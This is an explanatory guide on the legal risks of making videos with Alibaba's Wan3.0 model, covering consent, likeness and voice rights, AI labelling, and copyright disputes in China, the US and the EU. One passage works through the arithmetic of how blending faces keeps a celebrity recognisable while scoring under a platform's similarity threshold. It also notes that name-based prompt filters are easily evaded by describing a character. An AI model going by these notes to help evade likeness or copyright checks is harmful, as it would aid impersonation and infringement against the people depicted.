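No celebrity, film studio or rights group appears to have objected publicly to a particular Wan3.0 clip between 6 August, when the beta opened, and early December. Alibaba does not seem to have commented publicly on the subject either. Little-noticed complaints may still have appeared on Chinese social media or in local news.

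Complaints about other companies' models are easy to mistake for objections to Wan3.0. For example, the agent of the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow publicly questioned AI clips of him, but those clips came from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, according to The Standard's *Bytedance latest AI model raise copyright concerns*.

The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody has misused Wan3.0 in this way. Viewers usually can't tell which model made a clip, and press reports on Chinese likeness disputes often don't name the model.

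### Why the question arises

Alibaba has promoted this use since Wan2.6. In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.6 Series Enabling Everyone to Star in Videos* (2025), the company invited creators to appear in generated videos as themselves and in their own voices. Creators uploaded a video of a person, and the model reproduced that person's appearance and voice. Alibaba expected this to change how people make short dramas. Most of the Chinese disputes have since arisen in that industry.

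Wan3.0 can take a face from a photograph and a voice from a separate recording, so a profile picture and a few seconds of an interview could be enough to try making a video of someone. APPSO found the facial features and skin in Wan3.0's clips more finely detailed, which helps people who want to star in their own films but also helps those who want to impersonate a stranger.

Editing real footage may be riskier than inventing a scene. Alibaba Cloud lets users change a person's appearance, clothing, age and dialogue while keeping everything else the same. If someone changes one sentence in a real interview, viewers will still recognise the room, the clothes and the gestures, and may believe the new sentence because of them.

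404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reports that people who make AI pornography as a hobby adopted Wan2.1, an earlier open-weight model in the series, within about 24 hours of its release. The article also describes a community that makes intimate videos of real people without their consent. Because Wan3.0 is closed, Alibaba can inspect and refuse requests to it, which it could not do with a downloaded model.

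### What Alibaba requires and refuses

Alibaba does not appear to have published a list of requests that Wan3.0 refuses. Alibaba Cloud's API reference lists no field for a consent form or an identity check, so a photo of a film star goes into the same field as a photo of the user. Alibaba may still screen the files after receiving them. A successful request doesn't mean the user had the right to make the clip.

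The company's written rules are stricter for trials than for paid use. Alibaba Cloud sets them out in its service-specific terms for Model Studio, which were online in this form on 28 July, nine days before the beta. Users of trial services must follow these rules:

- They must not infringe anyone's legal rights, either with the material they submit or with the result.
- They should not submit personal information. Alibaba collects what they submit and warns that it may appear in the output.
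- For voice cloning, they may upload only recordings of their own voice. Another person's voice is not allowed, and neither is a child's.
- They must not remove or alter an "AI-generated" label that the service adds.
- They may use the results only to evaluate the model, unless Alibaba states otherwise. They may not publish them or use them commercially.

A photograph of a recognisable face is personal information, so the second rule seems to conflict with Alibaba's invitation to users to star in their own videos. The voice rule has no exception for speakers who consent, so an advertising agency shouldn't clone an actor's voice in a trial even if the actor has signed a contract. The agency couldn't use a trial clip in the advertisement anyway.

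These trial rules do not automatically apply to paid API requests. Paying customers have to read Alibaba's main service agreements, which these rules supplement. Alibaba makes users of its trials and application tools solely responsible for legal disputes over the generated content and requires them to compensate it for its losses. Buying through another company doesn't avoid Alibaba's rules. Vercel, for example, subjects the use of Wan3.0 to Alibaba Cloud's terms and privacy policies.

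### The law on faces and voices

Several countries' laws can apply to one clip, depending on where the person lives, where the company is based and where people watch it.

#### China

China's Civil Code gives people rights over the production, use and publication of their likeness, as Joanne Kuai, a media researcher at RMIT University in Australia, explains in the Lowy Institute's *Losing face?*. Because those rights cover production, a clip of a famous actor could infringe them even if it is made only for an internal presentation.

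China's Civil Code defines a portrait as an external image by which a specific person can be identified, so an AI character doesn't have to be an exact copy to count as one. Intellectual property lawyer Li Yunkai told the state-run newspaper Global Times that what matters is whether the general public can identify the person, and that comments under the video can serve as evidence of this (Li Hang, 2026, *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*). A company that distributes the clip may be liable as well as the one that made it. A vulgar scene, a false endorsement or an unflattering storyline can also infringe the person's right to their reputation.

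The Civil Code protects voices under the same provisions as portraits. In a September 2026 opinion on AI, the Supreme People's Court said that using someone's voice as training material without consent may infringe their rights, and so may imitating their timbre, intonation and pronunciation to produce speech that listeners would recognise as theirs. Giving Wan3.0 a recording of a known actor and asking for a new line is much like what the court described, even if the actor's face never appears.

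Faces and voices are also personal data. China treats facial data as sensitive, and separate measures on facial recognition have applied since 1 June 2025. According to a presentation published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, a company must explain the purpose, method and scope and get explicit consent before it extracts a singer's voiceprint to train a model. It is less clear whether the same steps apply when the model only imitates a recording for one clip, but following them is the cautious choice.

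#### The United States

The main protection in the US is the right of publicity, which RADII's *AI Gone Wild* defines as the right to control commercial use of one's image and likeness. It applies most clearly to advertisements. News reports and satire usually have more freedom, and the details vary by state.

Some states have added rules for AI. In 2024, California's governor signed a law that requires actors' and performers' consent to use their digital replicas, MPR News (2025) reported. Tennessee amended its law the same year to cover imitations of a person's voice. By October 2025, a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, had the support of talent agencies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI, but it had not become law. Its current status is worth checking before planning an American campaign.

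#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires people and companies that publish deepfakes professionally to disclose that the content was generated or altered by AI. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A clip of a real chef praising a frying pan she has never used counts. In an obviously artistic or satirical work, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

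Under the Act, this duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, four days before the Wan3.0 beta. The EU has been revising other parts of the Act's timetable, so publishers should check the current text. Disclosure doesn't replace permission, because EU data protection law applies to the chef's photograph and voice recording even if the finished clip has a large label.

### Visible and hidden labels

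Wan3.0 adds no visible watermark unless the user sets "watermark" to true. Alibaba Cloud's API reference doesn't mention hidden labels, so it is unclear whether every clip has one.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require both a visible and a hidden label on AI-generated content. The visible label tells viewers that AI made the content, and in a video it must appear at the start. The hidden label is data in the file that records the same fact and identifies the service provider. A provider may supply a clip without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts the duty to add one, but the provider must then keep records for at least six months. This exception may be why Alibaba can leave the watermark off.

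The rules make a hidden label likely in clips generated for customers in China. A label is less likely in a clip from Frankfurt or Virginia, although the AI Act also requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way. Users can check a file with a program that displays metadata, the descriptive data stored with a video, by looking for the field that the Chinese technical standard calls "AIGC". A file without this field could still have a signal hidden in the picture.

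Viewers don't see hidden data, and video editors and social networks often remove metadata when they convert a file, so a publisher also needs a visible label.

### Two disputes from November 2026

#### Zhao Liying and Hongguo Short Drama

The actress Zhao Liying has sued over the alleged unauthorised use of her likeness in connection with Hongguo Short Drama, a popular Chinese app. The defendants are Beijing Bimo Liuxiang Technology, which is associated with the app, its parent company Beijing Douyin Information Service, and a person named Shi. A court in Beijing's Mentougou district scheduled a hearing for 10 November. Li Hang reported on the case two days later, drawing on a company database and another newspaper, but did not give an outcome.

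Social media users posted clips from AI-generated dramas on Hongguo in which characters' faces and voices resembled Zhao's. Posts like these could help show that the public recognises her. Li Hang doesn't name the model that made the clips. ByteDance owns Douyin and makes Seedance, but that doesn't show that anyone used Seedance, and nothing connects the case to Wan3.0.

Zhao has sued companies connected with the platform, so the case matters to businesses that only publish other people's videos. A cheap drama may come from a small studio that is hard to find, but the platform has a known address and can pay damages. If the court holds the platform liable, platforms will have a strong reason to ask uploaders for proof of consent.

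Other actors have had similar disputes. OECD's *AI-Generated Faces in Chinese Short Drama Spark Portrait Rights Infringement Controversy* (2026) describes a drama on Zhejiang TV with characters who resembled Xiao Zhan and Wang Yibo, whose studios pursued legal action. Another entry in the same incident database, OECD's *Chinese Celebrities and Authors Targeted by AI Deepfake and Generative Content Infringement*, covers the actor Jackson Yee and reports legal action and the removal of content. Software wrote both summaries, so they show the kinds of claims people make but aren't reliable accounts of each case. Removal is the quickest remedy for an actor, but a drama released in bulk may have earned most of its money before it is removed.

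China's National Radio and Television Administration is running a campaign against vulgar and repetitive short dramas from 1 November to the end of December, with "face theft" and "voice theft" among its main targets.

#### Peng Yuchang and blended faces

In November, the actor Peng Yuchang's studio complained about a short video whose main character looked and sounded strikingly like him. It alleged that someone had used his features without permission to train AI and blend faces, and told those responsible to stop. Jiang (2026), in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns*, reports the studio's public statement but no lawsuit, and does not name a model.

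Ordinary face-swapping software starts with one source face and one target face. It lines up landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, adjusts for the angle of the head, and lays the source face over the target. An investigator can look for the photograph the source face came from.

Face blending starts by converting each face into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vector represents features such as the shape of the nose, the distance between eyebrows and eyes, the skin tone and habitual expressions. The software combines several vectors:

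**z** = *w*₁**z**₁ + *w*₂**z**₂ + … + *w*ₙ**z**ₙ

Each **z** on the right is one person's vector, and each *w* is the weight given to that person. The weights add up to 1. An image model then turns the combined vector into a face that doesn't match any photograph.

Suppose an actor gets a weight of 0.5 and two unrelated people get 0.25 each. Face-matching software often compares vectors by the angle between them, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. If the three original vectors have equal length and are completely unrelated, the new face's similarity to the actor is:

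0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.82

The blended face's similarity to each of the other two is only 0.41. The actor supplied half of the mixture but dominates the result. A platform that removes faces scoring above 0.85 would let the blended face through, although fans might recognise him at once. Real faces and software are less simple than this example, but Yang Jinwei of the Beijing company RealAI describes the same effect. Some creators keep enough of a celebrity's face for viewers to recognise and change enough to get past automated checks.

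Blending makes it harder to prove where a face came from, which matters for the studio's claim about AI training. A portrait-rights claim is easier because the legal test is whether the public recognises Peng. His lawyers could use viewers' comments as evidence without knowing how the face was made. If they do need to show how it was made, the producer's prompts, source images and project files would be better evidence than the finished face.

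Alibaba doesn't list a face-blending control for Wan3.0. A user could ask for a mix of faces in the prompt, or blend photographs in another program and submit the result as a reference image. Either way, a person whom viewers still recognise could bring a legal claim.

### The market in licensed faces

Producers in China can pay for a face instead of copying one. On licensing platforms, applicants upload photographs of their face and whole body from several angles, verify their identity and sign an agreement. They can set their own price and choose which types of content they are willing to appear in. Li Hang (2026), in *Rent your face for AI dramas?*, gives these prices, most of them from the state broadcaster CCTV:

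| Type of licence | Price |
|---|---|
| An ordinary person's face in one short video | About 100 yuan ($15) |
| Minimum on some platforms | 500 yuan (about $75) |
| A professional actor's face | Several thousand yuan |
| Highest listings | 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) |

Kuai cites a narrower range of $15 to $700 from the technology magazine Rest of World. It may be narrower because it covers what people are paid, while 10,000 yuan is an asking price. Even the cheapest licence costs almost three times the 36 yuan that Alibaba charges for a 30-second clip at 1080p. Paying for real faces would be a large expense for a producer who makes hundreds of clips with invented characters.

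Many productions don't need a real person's face. Image models have become better at keeping an invented character consistent, and the micro-drama company Sanxing develops its own faces by generating many versions and adding imperfections. The real faces most in demand are therefore those of celebrities and popular short-drama actors, which attract viewers.

Joey Wong, who retired from acting in 2004, licensed her younger face for an 87-second game trailer released in July. China Daily's *AI doubles of veteran stars spark debate* (2026) identifies the tools as NetEase's DM Monet and generative AI from ByteDance's Volcano Engine. The actor Lawrence Ng, 62, licensed his face as it looked at 20 for use in an AI film. His contract limits the use to that film, and he didn't have to take part in the production.

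An ordinary person may get a much worse contract. Li Yunkai warns that one signature can cover several productions, AI training and transfer to other companies. A man who accepts 100 yuan for a toothpaste advertisement could then find his face in a film about fraud. Withdrawing consent may not undo the damage if a company has already trained a model on his photographs. Kuai also argues that one small payment can let a studio profit from a face for years, and suggests considering contract terms for renewed consent or further payment if the use continues.

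### From consent to publication

If a clip doesn't need a particular person, an invented one is the better choice because it avoids most of the work below. The clip still needs a check for accidental resemblance to a real person, and it may need labelling.

#### Written consent

The agreement should name the material, the clip, the places where it will appear and the end date. Permission to use a face shouldn't be assumed to include the voice. For a small bicycle shop, the core of it could read:

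> Spoke & Sons may use the two photographs of me taken on 3 December 2026 and my ten-second voice recording to make one 30-second advertisement for its repair service. It may send them to Alibaba Cloud for this purpose, and may show the advertisement on its website and Instagram page until 31 March 2027. The script and the finished clip need my approval. The shop may not change my age, make me endorse anything else, put me in a sexual or political scene, use the files to train an AI model, or give them to anyone else. I may withdraw my consent by email, and the shop will then take the advertisement down within three days. My fee is £200.

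A lawyer should adapt this to the country and the job. The promise about training binds only the shop, not Alibaba, so the shop has to check Alibaba's terms on training and deletion, as it would for a confidential document.

The person should approve the finished clip, because Wan3.0 may add dialogue, expressions or gestures that weren't in the script. If the shop later edits the clip, even by changing one sentence, the person should approve it again. An employee may find it hard to refuse an employer, so the shop should offer an alternative, such as an invented character.

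#### Accidental resemblance

An invented character can still resemble a real person. In March, the Chinese production company Yaoke Media introduced two AI-generated actors, and many viewers noticed that they looked strikingly like real stars. NetEase's *AI演员撞脸多位明星* (2026) reported that lawyers saw a possible infringement. Prompts that describe a type of celebrity probably increase the risk. Alibaba's sample prompt describes a "well-groomed young heartthrob actor" with a Korean hairstyle, which fits many famous men.

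Before publication, the producer should show a still to people from the intended audience and ask, "Does this remind you of anyone?" Naming the suspected celebrity in the question would influence the answers. The producer should then play the voice without the picture and ask the same question. An image search may find a resemblance that the testers missed.

If one viewer in ten would recognise a certain actor, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten testers will, and a 12% chance that none of twenty will. If two testers independently name the same person, it is sensible to change the face or voice. No court has set this threshold, but two matching answers to an open question are unlikely to be chance. The comments are also worth reading after publication, since viewers may spot a resemblance that the testers missed.

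#### Labelling

A plain label such as "AI-generated video" should appear in the picture from the first frame and stay long enough to read. If the clip alters real footage, a label such as "This interview has been altered with AI" is more informative. The publisher should also use the platform's AI label if there is one, because captions can disappear when people share a video.

Setting Wan3.0's "watermark" option to true is a useful start to labeling a clip. The API reference doesn't specify the mark's wording, size or position, so the publisher should check that it meets the local rules and stays visible after cropping. Adding the label in a video editor gives more control over these details.

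#### Records

The producer should keep the signed agreement, the source photographs and recordings, the prompt, the settings, the approved clip and the publication dates. They should also save the task number and Alibaba's full reply before the 24-hour limit. For an invented character, early drafts and the resemblance test results can help show that nobody set out to copy a star, but they are no defence if the public recognises the star anyway.

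These files contain sensitive data, so only the people who need them should have access. The publisher should put the agreement's end date in a calendar and keep a list of every page where the clip appears. With that list, it can find and remove every copy it controls if the person withdraws consent or someone else complains that the clip resembles them.

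## Copyrighted characters and films

A clip from Wan3.0 raises three separate copyright questions: whether Alibaba was allowed to train the model on protected films, whether the clip copies a protected work, and who is liable if it does. The user, Alibaba, or a company that resold access to the model could be liable.

If a student uses Wan3.0 to generate a clip of Darth Vader queuing for a train ticket, a court could find that the model's training was lawful but that the clip copies a Disney character. The court could then excuse Alibaba because the student asked for Vader, or hold both of them responsible.

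### Training data

Alibaba has not disclosed which films, if any, it used to train Wan3.0. Alibaba Cloud's general statement on training data, *Qwen/Wan* (2026), covers the company's language and video models together and was last updated on 4 January, seven months before the beta. It lists publicly available information from the internet, non-public data from partners, material from labelling services and paid contractors, and synthetic data from Alibaba's own models.

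Calling material "publicly available" doesn't mean that Alibaba had permission to copy it. Anyone can watch a film trailer online, but the studio still owns the copyright. The partners' data could include licensed films, perhaps from Alibaba's own entertainment group, but Alibaba hasn't said so. Alibaba released the weights for Wan2.2, but the European Open Source AI Index found no description of that model's data sources.

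#### Fair use in the United States

In the United States, whether training is lawful depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about books, the judge accepted training as fair use but not the company's collection of pirated copies. Datamation's *Disney, Universal, and Warner Bros Sue Chinese AI Firm MiniMax* explains that downloading books from pirate sites wasn't reasonably necessary when the company could have bought them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

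Midjourney, an American company whose models generate images and video, also relies on fair use. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing it over pictures of characters such as Bart Simpson. Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, reports that the company also argues that if the studios privately train AI on unlicensed work, the practice must be customary in the industry. Midjourney wants their internal documents to prove it. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called this a fishing expedition and said they want Midjourney to stop copying their films and shows, not to shut it down. Such documents could weaken the studios' claim that training harms the market for their work, though hypocrisy by the studios wouldn't make Midjourney's copying lawful.

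On 29 September, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). A studio that sued Alibaba in the United States could ask for Wan3.0's training data in the same way.

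#### Chinese copyright law

Chinese law is stricter on paper. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and training AI isn't among them. *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (2026), by 蔡敬 and 邱洁心, lawyers at the Chinese firm JT&N, concludes that developers can't rely on Article 24 to excuse training on unlicensed works.

A 2011 opinion from the Supreme People's Court may offer a way around Article 24's list of exceptions. It lets judges weigh factors much like those in American fair use law when innovation makes this necessary. Lawyers disagree about whether the opinion permits new exceptions or only helps judges apply the existing ones. Chinese courts have been more lenient towards AI training than Article 24 suggests.

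### The Seedance 2.0 dispute

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, and users quickly posted many clips on social media that showed Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants or imitated real actors. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, protested the same day. Disney and Paramount then sent cease-and-desist letters. Disney accused ByteDance of treating its characters like "free public domain clip art", Ars Technica reported in *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026).

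ByteDance promised to add safeguards but didn't say what they would be. By 20 February, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony had also written to the company. That day, the MPA sent its first such letter to a major AI company, demanding that ByteDance describe its specific steps in writing within a week, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

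#### The August agreement

ByteDance and the US Motion Picture Association announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August, a week before Wan3.0's full launch. It covers Seedance and ByteDance's image model Seedream on services including TikTok, the video editor CapCut and Dreamina, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). They also committed to further cooperation as the technology develops.

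ByteDance's copyright agreement with the MPA isn't a licence, so it doesn't give Seedance users the right to make their own Spider-Man film. AskFuzz's *ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood MPA*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says the studios receive no payment for their catalogues.

The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* noted that neither side has described the safeguards, so it is unclear what they do. A video service can block characters' names in prompts, compare uploaded pictures with a library of known characters, or check the finished frames before delivering a clip. A name filter is the easiest to get around, since a user can describe a sponge in square trousers without naming the character. Checking the finished frames would catch that clip, but it might also block a lawful parody or an unrelated advertisement that shows a sponge.

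In *Fostering Responsible Innovation*, the Motion Picture Association confirms that ByteDance adopted new safeguards after receiving its feedback, and says it is still watching for infringement. It gives no figures on how often the safeguards work.

#### No public demand on Alibaba

The studios don't appear to have made a comparable public demand of Alibaba. The MPA's page describes its actions over Seedance 2.0, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Midjourney, but doesn't mention any Alibaba model. A studio may still have written to Alibaba privately.

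Alibaba may be blocking famous characters, or few clips of them may have attracted attention. Nobody seems to have published a test that would show which explanation is right. The August agreement is between the MPA and ByteDance, so it does not protect Alibaba's users.

### The studios' suit against MiniMax

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over Hailuo AI, its image and video service. The studios' cases against MiniMax and Midjourney focus on what users can generate, while most earlier AI copyright suits focused on training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). Copying is also easier to prove in outputs than in training, because a studio's lawyer can type a prompt and save the result, but usually needs the developer's files to show what the model was trained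 on.

On 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case. He found the studios' allegations plausible enough for the case to continue, but has not ruled on whether they are true. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) sets out the objections and his answers.

The two defendant companies, based in Shanghai and Singapore, argued that American courts had no jurisdiction over them. The judge ruled that their application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was sufficient grounds for jurisdiction at this stage. Alibaba would probably find it harder to contest jurisdiction, because it offers Wan3.0 from a server region in Virginia.

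The defendants also argued that the studios hadn't shown valid copyrights in the characters, separate from the films. The judge cited *DC Comics v. Towle*, a case about Batmobile replicas, which held that copyright covers sufficiently distinctive parts of a work, including comic-book characters. A user can therefore infringe by making new footage of a character, without copying any scene or line of dialogue. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026) reports that the judge's order includes a picture of R2-D2 and C-3PO from the studios' examples.

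Finally, the defendants called the studios' theory of infringement inadequate. The judge considered it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing images. He also let the studios pursue a claim that MiniMax encouraged its users to infringe. According to the studios, MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", used their superheroes in its ads, and paid Instagram users to promote the service with such images. It also kept the service running after the studios sent a warning letter.

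Studios could sue MiniMax more easily than Alibaba because of MiniMax's advertising. Alibaba's sample prompts for Wan3.0 feature characters such as a cowgirl and an ink-wash swordsman, so studios would have less evidence that Alibaba invited users to copy their films.

#### The Supreme Court's March ruling

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court limited internet service providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement, which may also help developers. Midjourney has asked the court in its own case to narrow the studios' claims because of the decision. The studios replied that the decision doesn't protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

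A weakness of the comparison with internet providers is that they carry files somebody else made, while a video model generates the picture of Darth Vader itself. Even if Midjourney wins this argument, the studios could still claim that it infringes directly.

#### The case since May

The MiniMax case was still pending in August, and there is no sign of a judgment or settlement since. Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said that because of the case, US users who want permission to run H3 on their own machines must commit to content controls that comply with US law.

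### The Ultraman and Medusa rulings in China

Three cases show what Chinese courts expect from companies that offer AI models. Two are about Ultraman, a giant superhero from Japanese television, and the third is about an animated character called Medusa.

#### A website using another company's model

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that sent its users' requests through an API to another company's image model. When the Chinese licensee of Ultraman asked the site for a picture of the character, it returned a close likeness. The court held the website directly liable for reproducing and adapting Ultraman's original features, even though the site hadn't built the model.

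The website had no complaints system, didn't warn users against infringing other people's rights, and didn't clearly label its pictures as AI-generated. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the court ordered it to add measures such as keyword filters and to pay 10,000 yuan, far below the 300,000 claimed. The court refused to order Ultraman removed from the training data because the website hadn't trained the model.

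Developers who build an app on Wan3.0's API are in much the same position as this website. If a user generates Ultraman, the developers may face a claim as well as Alibaba. A complaints form, a clear warning and a filter for famous names are sensible precautions that may reduce the damages even if they don't prevent a claim.

#### A platform for training add-ons

The Hangzhou case concerned LoRAs, small add-ons that let an image model reproduce a particular character or style. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform, trained LoRAs on them and published the LoRAs for others to use. The platform argued that it offered a neutral tool with many lawful uses, that the users chose the pictures, and that it removed infringing material after complaints.

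The Hangzhou Internet Court agreed in September 2024 that the platform hadn't distributed the pictures itself. But the court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement, because the platform hadn't done enough to prevent it, and awarded 30,000 yuan. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that the appeal court said the platform should have known what its users were doing.

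The court was more lenient about training. It wrote that training can be fair use if there is no evidence that its purpose is to use a work's original expression, that it interferes with normal use of the work, or that it unreasonably harms the owner. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* calls this the first Chinese judgment to accept AI training as fair use. The precedent is weaker than that suggests because the appeal court upheld the result in December 2024 without reviewing the fair use question. 蔡敬 and 邱洁心 explain that the rights holder had appealed on other grounds.

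#### A user who sold Medusa

The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court took a different approach in April 2026. A user named Li had captured more than twenty pictures of Medusa from 斗破苍穹 (*Battle Through the Heavens*), trained two LoRAs on them, and published and sold the LoRAs on a platform. The court held that training a LoRA on a work infringes the reproduction right only when the LoRA generates something substantially similar to the original, because only then can other people see the work. Li's LoRAs could generate such images, so the court found him liable.

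The court did not hold the platform liable, because the platform had checked LoRAs before publication, let people report them and removed Li's after receiving notice. The court also thought the platform could not have spotted the infringement with ordinary care, since judging the similarity took some skill. That reasoning might not protect a provider if the copied character is as famous as Ultraman.

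These courts don't bind one another, and none of them ruled on a company that had gathered its own training data. Their rulings do suggest that a Chinese court would examine Alibaba's precautions as well as the clip. A user would have a weaker defence than Alibaba. Someone who uploads a picture of Medusa as reference material and publishes a recognisable clip of her would probably infringe under the Shanghai court's reasoning, because the clip lets people see her again.

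### Using film styles, footage and webpages

#### A clip in the style of a known film

Copyright protects distinctive characters, dialogue, music and closely copied scenes, but not a general style, such as pastel hotels filmed in symmetrical shots. Naming a film in the prompt may bring protected elements into the clip along with the style. In the MiniMax case, the studios alleged that Hailuo's outputs often contained costumes, accessories and background details that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

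A safer prompt describes the camera, light, colours and mood without naming the film. For example, "A weary courier crosses a desert in low evening sun, hand-held camera, dented machinery" leaves the courier's design to Wan3.0. It is also safer not to supply stills from the film and to turn off prompt rewriting. The language model that rewrites the prompt could add a title or a famous costume.

Someone who knows the film should then check the clip for specific borrowings, such as a helmet, a logo or a well-known line. A user who has never seen the film may still be liable. The Guangzhou court inferred that the website probably had access to Ultraman simply because he is so well known.

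#### An edit of someone else's footage

Editing footage is riskier than borrowing a style because Wan3.0 is supposed to keep everything that the prompt doesn't mention. If a hotel replaces the grey sky in a guest's holiday video with sunshine, almost everything else in the result is still the guest's work. The guest's permission to share the original doesn't necessarily include permission to change it. Even footage that the hotel paid for can be a problem, because a freelance camera operator may keep the copyright unless the contract transfers it.

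The hotel's safest option is to film its own terrace. Otherwise it needs a written licence that covers AI editing, sending the file to Alibaba, and use in advertising. If a song plays in the background, the hotel also needs permission to use it, or it can remove the sound.

Some footage online has a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission for reuse. "ND" in the licence's name rules out sharing edited versions, and "NC" rules out commercial use.

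If the hotel only wants to copy a camera movement, the clip needs to show much less of the original. But anyone can film a walk through a lobby on a phone and use that as the reference instead, which avoids the copyright question.

#### A video made from another site's webpage

Copyright protects the way someone expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. If a travel blog says that the island ferry leaves at nine and takes forty minutes, anyone can put those facts in a video, but the blogger still owns the jokes, photographs and hand-drawn map. If a user gives Wan3.0 a link to the blog, the narrator could repeat the blogger's sentences, and the clip might imitate the pictures.

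The user can lower the risk by collecting facts from several sources, writing them up in new words and submitting these notes instead of the link. It also helps to use only their own pictures. Anyone who submits the link can compare a transcript of the narration with the page and replace matching phrases. The site's terms of use may also forbid this kind of reuse.

Wikipedia is easier to use because its licence allows people to adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit the source and share the adaptation under the same licence. Alibaba's use of the Baidu Baike article on Wang Wei as an example doesn't mean its customers may use other articles from that site.

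### Ownership of the clip

Under Alibaba Cloud's terms for Model Studio, users can't claim intellectual property rights in clips from free trials. For paid clips, customers need to check the Model Studio Service Agreement and Alibaba Cloud's Product Service Agreement to see who owns the output and whether Alibaba gives an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses if somebody sues. Without a clear written indemnity, a business should assume that it will have to pay for its own defence. For trial services, Alibaba requires users to indemnify it instead.

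According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, Model Studio doesn't use API inputs or outputs for training. The documentation refers customers to the service agreements for details of how Alibaba Cloud processes and stores their data, so customers who upload valuable footage have reason to check that their contract contains the same promise.

Tencent Cloud, one of Alibaba's Chinese rivals, gives customers clearer ownership but little protection. Under its AI terms, the customer, rather than Tencent, owns both the submitted material and the result. The company doesn't promise that the result will be unique or unlike existing work, and an earlier copy of its terms rules out indemnities. An advertising agency could therefore own a clip under its contract with Tencent and still lose a lawsuit to Disney.

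#### Copyright in a generated clip

A contract can give the customer any rights that exist in a clip, but it can't create a copyright. In both China and the United States, whether a clip is protected by copyright depends on what a person contributed to it.

Chinese courts have ruled both for and against copyright in AI-generated pictures. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated picture of a woman because the user had chosen and refined the prompts and settings. The first court in the Medusa case refused to protect Li's pictures because he hadn't contributed enough creatively, according to HLC's summary. A clip generated from the prompt "a cat running on grass" would therefore probably have no protection in China. A user who wrote a detailed script, chose the camera positions and corrected several drafts would have a better case.

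The United States is stricter. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control over the result to count as its authors. Two months later, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. People can still own the parts they create themselves, such as a written script, their own drawing if it remains visible in the clip, or a creative arrangement of several clips.

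The writer of the post-office comedy with the barking parcel could hold copyright in the script in the United States, but probably not in the clerk's generated face or the framing of the shots. A competitor might be free to copy some of the pictures, though not the dialogue. A company that wants stronger protection can film its own actors, use Wan3.0 for a few effects, and keep the drafts and editing files to show which parts people made.
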